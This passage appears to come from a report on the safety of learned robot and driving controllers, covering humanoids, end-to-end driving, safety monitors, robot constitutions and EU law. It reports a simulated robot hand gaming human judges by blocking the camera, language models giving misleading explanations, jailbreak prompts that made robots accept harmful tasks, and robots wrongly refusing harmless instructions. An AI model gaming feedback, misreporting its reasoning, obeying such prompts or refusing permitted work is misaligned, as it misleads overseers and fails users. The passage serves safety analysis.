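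Companies don't always volunteer those records. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October 2023, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise published. Cruise's staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but poor internet connections interfered in three meetings and nobody pointed the dragging out. The lawyers found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars in California.

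## Learned controllers, mobile robots and humanoids

Investigators could trace the Cruise dragging of October 2023 to an engineer-written rule that made the car pull over after a side collision. A learned controller may contain no such rule, because it learns its behaviour from data. Other new machines walk on two legs or do whatever job they are given. Most of today's constraints rest on four assumptions, and at least one of them is false for each of these machines.

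| Assumption | Constraint that relies on it | Machine that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know the task beforehand | Risk assessment of a robot cell | A general-purpose robot that takes spoken instructions |
| The main hazard is contact | Limits on distance, speed and force | A household robot that mixes cleaning products |
| Stopping is safe | Emergency stops | A humanoid that falls without power |
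| Engineers can say which rule produced an action | Recalls and crash investigations | A car with an end-to-end driving model |

### Instructions nobody has assessed

An integrator can assess every task for an arm that unloads one press. But a workshop robot that could fetch, move, clean, open or hand over any of 100 objects in any of 20 places would have 10,000 possible instructions, and assessing them at six minutes each would take 1,000 hours. The assessment would still miss dangers that depend on the circumstances, such as when the robot is told to hand someone a cup, the cup is full of boiling water and the person is four years old.

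In 2025 the American company Figure AI showed two humanoids responding to a spoken request by putting away groceries they had not handled before. Nobody could have written a risk assessment for every item a household might buy.

### Harm without a collision

Suppose somebody tells a household robot to clean the bathroom, and it pours an acidic limescale remover into a toilet that already contains bleach. The mixture gives off chlorine gas. The robot moved slowly, touched nobody and used only the force needed to handle a bottle, so it stayed within every limit on speed, distance and force.

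A robot could also leave a toy on the stairs, stack boxes against a fire exit, bring somebody the wrong pills or, in a home, leave a harmful liquid where a toddler could drink it. Engineers can calculate a safe speed from the robot's mass, but they have no formula for these hazards and must think of each one before they can forbid it.

### A robot that falls when it stops

When a robot arm loses power, brakes lock its joints and it stays where it is. A humanoid needs its motors to stay upright. If it topples like a rigid pole of height L, its head reaches the floor at

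$$v = \sqrt{3gL}$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that is about 7 metres per second, or 16 mph. The limit for a 10 kg arm hitting somebody's chest was 0.6 metres per second. A real humanoid would probably fold at the knees and land more slowly, but it could still badly hurt anyone underneath.

From a lean of 5 degrees, the pole takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor. It could land anywhere in a circle of about 9 square metres, so people would have to stay out of that circle even when the robot was standing still.

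The robot could crouch before its power goes off, but crouching needs the battery, the computer, the joint sensors and several motors to work together, while an ordinary protective stop needs only a relay to open. Engineers would have to show that the crouch is about as reliable as the relay, which is much harder than showing that a relay will open.

### Humanoids at work before their standard

ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility. According to a proposal BSI published for a new standard, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that must balance, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, doesn't deal with factories. In the United States, a separate series, R15.08, covers industrial mobile robots, and ANSI lists a new part from 2026 on the duties of companies that use them.

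ISO 25785-1 is the standard meant to fill the gap for balancing robots. According to ISO, it covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they move on legs, wheels or anything else. It was a working draft in June 2025 and had become a committee draft by June 2026, so national experts were still commenting on it. The German standards body DIN began a project in March to adopt it (DIN, 2026).

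Even when finished, Part 1 will cover only the robot. A later Part 2 will cover how factories install and use the robot, and will probably include many of the decisions about where people may stand. The draft also excludes workplaces open to the public, robots steered by remote control, and hazards from loads such as molten metal.

Ojha (2026), in *BMW की फैक्ट्री में इंसानों की तरह काम कर रहे Humanoid Robot*, describes a video of four Figure 03 humanoids already working at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. One pulls a trolley towards itself, identifies car parts in several containers, sorts them into the trolley and walks back to its charging station. Figure AI says nobody controls the robots while they do this. An earlier model spent about ten months of 2025 placing sheet metal for welding and helped build some 30,000 cars.

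The BMW job is much narrower than "tidy the workshop". The task is always to sort parts, so an integrator can still assess it even though the parts may lie at odd angles or behind one another. The difficulty is balance, because a single learned system, Helix 02, controls it along with the robot's hands, legs and body. If a safety controller cut off Helix 02, something else would have to keep the robot upright.

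These accounts come from the companies and give no injury or fall rates. According to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026), people still work faster than the humanoids, so employers will want to speed the robots up.

Some employers avoid the problem by keeping people away from the robots. Digit, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia, where it works in an area separate from the staff. Separation is sensible while no standard exists, but it gives up much of the benefit of a robot built to work in spaces designed for people.

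### Driving without a rule to point to

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that maps sensor data to a path for the car, replacing the separate stages of detection, tracking, prediction and planning. Engineers train it largely on recordings of human driving.

One advantage of an end-to-end model is that it doesn't have to label a person before it responds. In Tempe, Uber's software stopped using Elaine Herzberg's earlier movement each time it changed her label. An end-to-end model can also learn from cues that no engineer defined, such as the way somebody leans before stepping off a kerb.

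Learned controllers are harder to correct than hand-written code. In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because a feature let them roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. Engineers had written that feature, so they could disable it with a software update. Tesla has since replaced most of its hand-written code for city driving with neural networks. If a network had learned to roll through stop signs because the drivers in its training data did, engineers would have no such feature to disable. They would have to change the data, train the network again and check that it had not become worse at something else.

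After the Santa Monica collision, NHTSA asked Waymo for the paths its car had predicted for other road users. A model that plans its car's path directly from camera images need not make such predictions, so investigators could also lose this evidence.

Developers can train a model to report what it detects, or to explain its choice in words, but the explanation may be wrong. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible explanations that never mentioned the pattern.

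Engineers have never been able to explain every action of a robotaxi. Even a car with hand-written planning rules uses a neural network to detect people, and if it fails to detect a child, nobody can trace the error to a line of code. End-to-end driving also uses a neural network to choose the car's actions, so the same problem applies to them.

### A simple monitor over a learned controller

One response is to leave the learned controller unchanged and check its commands. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the general method in 2001, in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". When the learned controller proposes a command, a much simpler program, the monitor, calculates where that command would leave the machine a moment later and whether a backup action, such as braking, would then still prevent harm. If it would, the monitor lets the command through; otherwise it carries out the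 backup action.

Engineers have to prove that the backup action is safe from the starting position and that the monitor blocks every command that would make the backup action unsafe. The machine then stays safe at every step, whatever the neural network outputs, so engineers don't need to understand the network.

For a wheeled robot near a person, the monitor could use a version of the protective separation distance:

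$$D = v(\Delta + t) + \frac{v^2}{2a} + v_h\left(\Delta + t + \frac{v}{a}\right)$$

Here v is the speed that the command would produce, Δ the time until the next check, t the delay before the brakes act, a the deceleration and v<sub>h</sub> the person's walking speed. Suppose Δ and t are both 0.1 seconds, the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared and the person walks at 1.6 metres per second. The robot then needs 3.3 metres at a speed of 2 metres per second and 1.6 metres at 1 metre per second. If the person is 2.5 metres away and the network commands 2 metres per second, the monitor rejects the command and brakes the robot.

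The best-known success of this kind is a system that monitors human pilots instead of a neural network. The US Air Force has fitted it to F-16 fighters since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and pulls up at the last moment if the pilot has not. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede" above avoiding a crash, because pilots would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them.

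The Tempe crash offers some evidence that independent monitors help on the road. Volvo's emergency braking didn't depend on Uber's software and would probably have prevented the collision if Uber had left it on.

Nvidia announced a related design for cars in January 2026, in which a conventional driving system runs beside the learned one and a third program chooses between them. This is harder than checking a distance, because the third program has to detect when the learned system is in a situation it can't handle.

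A monitor has three main limits. It can only protect people it detects, so if it takes its data from the same neural network as the controller, it will miss anyone the network misses. It also needs a safe backup action, which a humanoid may not have. Finally, it can only enforce rules based on something it can measure. Engineers can write an inequality for distance, but not for whether a bottle belongs in a particular toilet.

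### A written constitution for a robot

To guard against hazards like the mixed cleaning products, some researchers give the robot a list of written principles, which they call a constitution. A language model that can also interpret images checks each instruction against the principles and rejects it if it conflicts with them.

Google DeepMind used an early version of the constitution in 2024 in its AutoRT project, which ran up to 20 robots at once in its offices. Among other things, it barred the robots from attempting tasks involving people, animals or sharp objects. The robots also stopped if the force on their joints passed a threshold, and a human supervisor kept them in sight and had a switch to turn them off.

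*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, introduced a test of the idea called the ASIMOV Benchmark. The benchmark uses dangerous situations built from real images and hospital injury reports. Each test item describes a context, sometimes with a picture, and gives an instruction. The model judges whether the instruction is desirable or, if it has been given a constitution, whether the instruction breaks the rules. The researchers compare its answers with human judgements.

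They also had a model draft constitutions from the dangerous situations, then look for cases where a rule would give a bad result and amend it. For example, a rule against handling knives might gain an exception for slicing bread at the owner's request. Adding exceptions makes a constitution fit known cases better, but it also makes the constitution longer and may make it less useful in new cases.

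The best result, 84.3% agreement with people, came from using a generated constitution. Agreement was lower with no constitution or with those written by people, which included Asimov's three laws. The tests used models from early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. A second version of the benchmark, released in September 2025, uses generated images and videos of situations turning dangerous, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

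An agreement rate of 84.3% would be too low to rely on. Suppose a household robot receives 1,000 instructions, ten of them dangerous, and its model judges 84.3% of each kind correctly. It would refuse about eight of the dangerous instructions and follow about two. It would also refuse about 155 harmless ones, so roughly 95% of its refusals would be mistakes. Ordinary instructions are probably easier to judge than benchmark questions, but an owner whose robot wrongly refused anywhere near that many would look for a way to turn the refusals off.

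Prompts can also make a language model violate its principles. In 2024, Alexander Robey and colleagues automatically generated prompts that made three robots with language models accept harmful tasks, and reported success in every case they tried. No prompt would have changed a force limit held in a separate safety controller.

### Training on human judgements

Instead of writing principles, engineers can show people examples of behaviour and train the machine on their reactions. Paul Christiano and colleagues published an influential version in 2017. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one. The researchers then trained a model to give each clip a score r, such that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B was

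$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Finally, the controller practised until it earned high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip without anyone having to define one, using about 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour to make.

In a well-known failure from the same research, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, and the judges rewarded it because it appeared to be grasping the object. Similarly, a judge watching video from a car's front camera may approve of a pass that left a cyclist very little room if the cyclist was out of view.

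Researchers now use similar methods for driving. In 2025, Waymo released recordings of rare and difficult situations in which experts had rated several possible paths for the car from 0 to 10. The model Poutine won that year's competition with an average score of 7.99. Its developers trained it on ordinary driving data, then adjusted it with fewer than 500 rated scenes. On a separate set of scenes, the paths that human drivers took scored 8.13.

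That is a strong result from very little human feedback, but no car drove the paths. The test compared a few seconds of planned movement with the experts' ratings, so it could not show how small errors might compound during driving.

The method also hides disagreement among judges. Suppose 60% prefer that a car wait behind a cyclist and 40% prefer that it pass. The formula gives waiting a score only 0.4 higher, but a controller that always takes the highest-scoring action will wait every time. If the next group of judges splits the other way, a controller trained on their preferences will always pass, so whoever recruits the judges helps decide how cars treat cyclists.

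### What EU law will require from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027 and includes rules for machines that learn, whose behaviour it calls "self-evolving". According to its preamble, newer machines can learn new actions while working on defined tasks in structured environments, and future ones may work in unstructured places such as construction sites.

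An independent body must assess any safety component whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law. If a learned system performs a safety function inside a larger machine, only that system needs this assessment. A camera that uses a self-evolving network to detect people and stop a robot would therefore need outside assessment. A network that only decides how to sort parts would probably not, provided something else keeps people safe. This gives manufacturers a reason to put safety functions in a simple monitor.

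The final text from the Council of the European Union (2023) sets further requirements for control systems whose behaviour evolves.

| Requirement | Example for a factory humanoid |
|---|---|
| The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | It may sort parts in one bay but not wander into the next |
| Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that creates a hazard, even during learning | It may learn a faster grip but not raise its own speed limit |
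| Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety decisions, kept for one year | An authority can check why it did not stop |
| People must be able to correct the machine at all times | The maker can't sell a network that nobody is able to change |
| Where relevant, it must tell operators what it is going to do and why | It signals before it turns or lifts |

The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover how it intends the machine's behaviour to evolve. This requirement is reasonable for a robot that sorts parts, but much harder to meet for a household robot that does whatever its owner says. Restricting the robot to its defined task excludes almost nothing if the manufacturer defines that task as "household chores". The restriction works if the manufacturer lists 50 chores instead, but then the robot is no longer general-purpose.

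The annex that sets these requirements doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a machine that keeps learning after sale. It is less clear whether it also covers a network that the maker trained and froze before sale, although freezing a network doesn't make its mistakes easier to predict.

For humanoids, some of the general rules may cause more trouble than the rules on learning. Once a machine has stopped, the maker must normally cut power to its motors. Losing power must not create a hazard, and the machine must be stable enough not to fall over. However, a machine may keep its power during a monitored stop, and an emergency stop may trigger protective movements such as a crouch. If the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the maker must come as close as it can. A humanoid that falls when its battery fails could therefore still be legal, but its maker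 would have to explain why it could not do better.

The regulation also directs designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", so a manufacturer will find it hard to justify a robot that is safe only if somebody watches it all day.

### How the AI Act treats machinery and vehicles

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on "high-risk" AI, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. As first adopted, it would have applied these duties directly to some machines, on top of the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and moved machinery from Section A to Section B of its list of product laws. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B.

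The AI Act's duties should instead reach machinery through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements to the regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, the regulation's own rules on learning machines will apply from January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

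Road vehicles were already in Section B. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), from ERTICO, which promotes intelligent transport, states that high-risk obligations will apply to vehicle safety components from 2 August 2028. This appears to be wrong, because the amended Act exempts products in Section B from those obligations. Instead, the Commission must take the obligations into account when it writes future rules under the vehicle-approval laws.

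| | Factory robots | Road vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Do the Act's high-risk duties apply directly? | No | No |
| What must the Commission do? | Reflect them in the Machinery Regulation | Take them into account in future vehicle rules |
| By when? | 2 August 2028 | No fixed date |

The Machinery Regulation doesn't cover vehicles that need EU road approval either. An end-to-end driving model therefore falls mainly under vehicle law, including the UN rules if the EU adopts them. The UN rules rely more on the maker's safety case than on specific duties for learned software. A learned safety camera on a factory robot will need an independent assessment, whereas a car's network will be approved as part of the whole vehicle. How closely the approval authority examines the network will depend on how much it knows about machine learning.

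### Fixed limits or ethical reasons

Engineers can respond to this by keeping to narrow limits they can verify and refusing to sell machines that need anything more. A speed limit works the same way whoever is talking to the robot, an inspector can test it in an afternoon, and whoever chose it can be asked why if it is too high. A language model's judgement that an instruction is acceptable has none of these properties.

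But a machine with only such limits will mix the bleach and the acid. Allen, Wallach and Smit argued in 2006 that complex machines have to recognise possible harm. Their argument is much stronger for household robots than it was for driverless trains, because nobody can list every dangerous combination of objects, people and requests. A model trained on text about chlorine gas might refuse a request that its designers never considered. This would move the robot some way from Moor's implicit ethical agents towards explicit ones, which work out an answer from ethical information.

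However, a model can represent a reason without reliably acting on it. Turpin's experiment showed that a stated reason may have little to do with the choice. After an accident, a company could also use the model's reasoning as an excuse by saying that the robot had weighed the risks. The people who wrote the constitution, chose the judges and decided to sell the robot would still be responsible.

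The two approaches can work together if the model cannot override the limits. It could refuse a task, slow down or ask a person, but not raise a speed or force limit or switch off a monitor. A mistake by the model would then usually cause a delay, and the same physical limits would still apply if someone tricked it.

This arrangement would sometimes prevent a good action. A robot might see a shelf falling towards a worker and have to exceed its force limit to push him clear. Someone who wants machines to act for ethical reasons could fairly say that keeping to the limit would then be wrong. But a model allowed to exceed the limit would have to recognise such emergencies correctly. If a real one occurs once in a million hours of work and the model wrongly detects one every 10,000 hours, it would shove people needlessly 100 times for each rescue. Until developers can show a far lower rate of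 false alarms, the fixed limit is the better choice.

Refusing can also cause harm. A robot whose rules forbid handling medicine could contribute to a death by declining to bring someone an inhaler. Makers should test for mistaken refusals as well as missed dangers and publish both rates, because a robot can score perfectly on one by doing badly on the other.
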